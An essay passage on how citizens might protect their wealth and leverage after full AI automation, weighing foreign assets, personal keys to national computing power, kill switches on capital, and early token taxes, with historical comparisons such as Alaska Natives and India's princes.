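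Foreign assets would fully protect their owners only if every host country respected foreigners' property and the owners' own government let them keep it. Neither is certain. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In 1940 and 1941 Britain, short of dollars for the war, required residents to give up American shares and paid them in pounds. Foreign assets therefore offer some protection against one bad government at home or one abroad, but not much in a major war.

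People who own machines abroad have no vote in the countries that regulate those machines. If everyone moves capital abroad to keep it safe, every government will find it harder to tax, including those that want to pay for a basic income. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this problem much worse. Today, with returns of 5 percent a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one. With returns of 100 percent, it would take no more than a year.

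### Keys to the machines

The protections so far rely on somebody else to punish a seizure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for citizens to do it themselves. The paper warns that governments might later withhold any wealth they distribute, so it also proposes giving each person a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to somebody else. Citizens could then respond to a seizure by withholding computing power, as workers withhold labour.

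The proposal takes up a single paragraph and leaves most of the details open. In the worked example, suppose that the keys covered half the country's computing and that output fell in proportion when computers stopped. A seizure that brought in $400 billion and otherwise cost $50 billion would no longer bring a net gain if people shut down 17.5 percent of output, which would require about 35 percent of key holders to take part. That is close to the turnout among individual American investors, who vote a third of their shares, though key holders would have a stronger reason to act. If only 2 percent took part, as with Vanguard's voting choices, the shutdown would cost the government $20 billion and the seizure would go ahead.

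They would also have to hold out until the government gave in, and the government could use the time to build computers without locks. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, lose about 30 percent of their value a year. At that rate, the chips a key controlled would be worth only a sixth of their original value after five years. Chipmakers would have to fit locks to every new generation, data-centre operators would have to leave them in place, and inspectors would have to check, all under rules that the government would have to enforce against itself.

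People might also give their power away. Most would presumably lease their computing for a steady rent, and the companies would ask for long contracts with no right to withdraw. A citizen who signed one would keep only a right to the income. If a few brokers held the keys to everyone's computing, the brokers would have the leverage, much as fund managers now cast small investors' votes.

Keys would also create dangers. Criminals could steal them or force people to hand them over, and a foreign government that hacked the system could stop much of the economy at once. Even a lawful strike might shut down hospitals or the water supply unless the designers exempted them, and the government would be tempted to exempt everything it needed. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to know where advanced chips are, partly through features in the chips' software. That would help inspectors find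 computers without locks, but a government with that much access might find a way around the locks.

### Kill switches

Trammell and Ho describe a more extreme design, in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment fitted with a device that let the citizen direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. They admit that this sounds cartoonish, and that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if done badly. They use the design to illustrate how far control over capital could go.

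Under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, a machine runs only with its owner's permission, given through a key. A kill switch would instead let the machine run until the owner stopped it. A government could defeat kill switches by blocking their signal, or by arresting a few organisers before other owners heard about the seizure, and the machines would keep working. If it blocked the signal from the keys, the machines would sit idle. Keys therefore protect owners better, though they also stop machines whenever an owner dies or forgets a password.

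In theory, the power to destroy a robot has the advantage of reducing what a ruler would gain by seizing it, as well as increasing what the ruler would lose. But a ruler might not believe the threat, because the owner would lose the income for good, whereas a striker loses only some wages. Owners could more believably threaten to shut a robot down if they could restart it later.

Accidents and malice would be hard to prevent with so many switches. If 340 million people had one and one in 100,000 misused it each year, there would be 3,400 incidents. That would be tolerable if each person could stop only one small machine, but disastrous if each could stop a shared power station. If it took thousands of people to stop a power station, they would find it as hard to organise as small shareholders do. Trammell and Ho compare wide ownership of capital to widespread gun ownership, which the American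 founders argued protects neighbours from an oppressive state. But people also misuse guns and fire them by accident. Kulveit's objection applies too, because a government would have reason to treat every owner as a security threat.

### Would it be too late to wait?

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must start taxing AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill use. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also supports acting early, since it implies that people who expect to lose power should use it to change the rules while they still can. But a later legislature can repeal the tax for the same reasons it would have refused to pass one. The laws most worth passing early are those that make it harder to seize owners' assets later.

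That applies most clearly to a constitutional amendment, which needs the broadest support. It also applies to personal title, because dividing up a fund gets harder once a government depends on its income. Keys are less urgent in one way, because chips wear out quickly. A government that still answered to voters could require locks on new chips and cover most of the country's computing within a few years. But the companies would have less and less reason to accept such a rule as they stopped needing workers.

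Some of this could reasonably wait, because nobody knows which assets will be valuable, how secure the locks would be or whether full automation will arrive. Workers' leverage would probably shrink over years, so people may have time to try keys on a few public data centres and see whether anyone can break them. But if they wait, they might not notice when their leverage has become too small to win anything more.

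Alaska Natives and India's princes both bargained while they could block something a government badly wanted. The princes accepted a yearly payment from the treasury and lost it within about 25 years, while Alaska Natives took land and voting shares in companies, which they still have. The outcomes differed partly because the princes were an unpopular elite, whereas Alaska Natives had a strong claim to the land and kept their votes. Alaska Natives also went on working, so their success does not show that property alone would have been enough to protect them.
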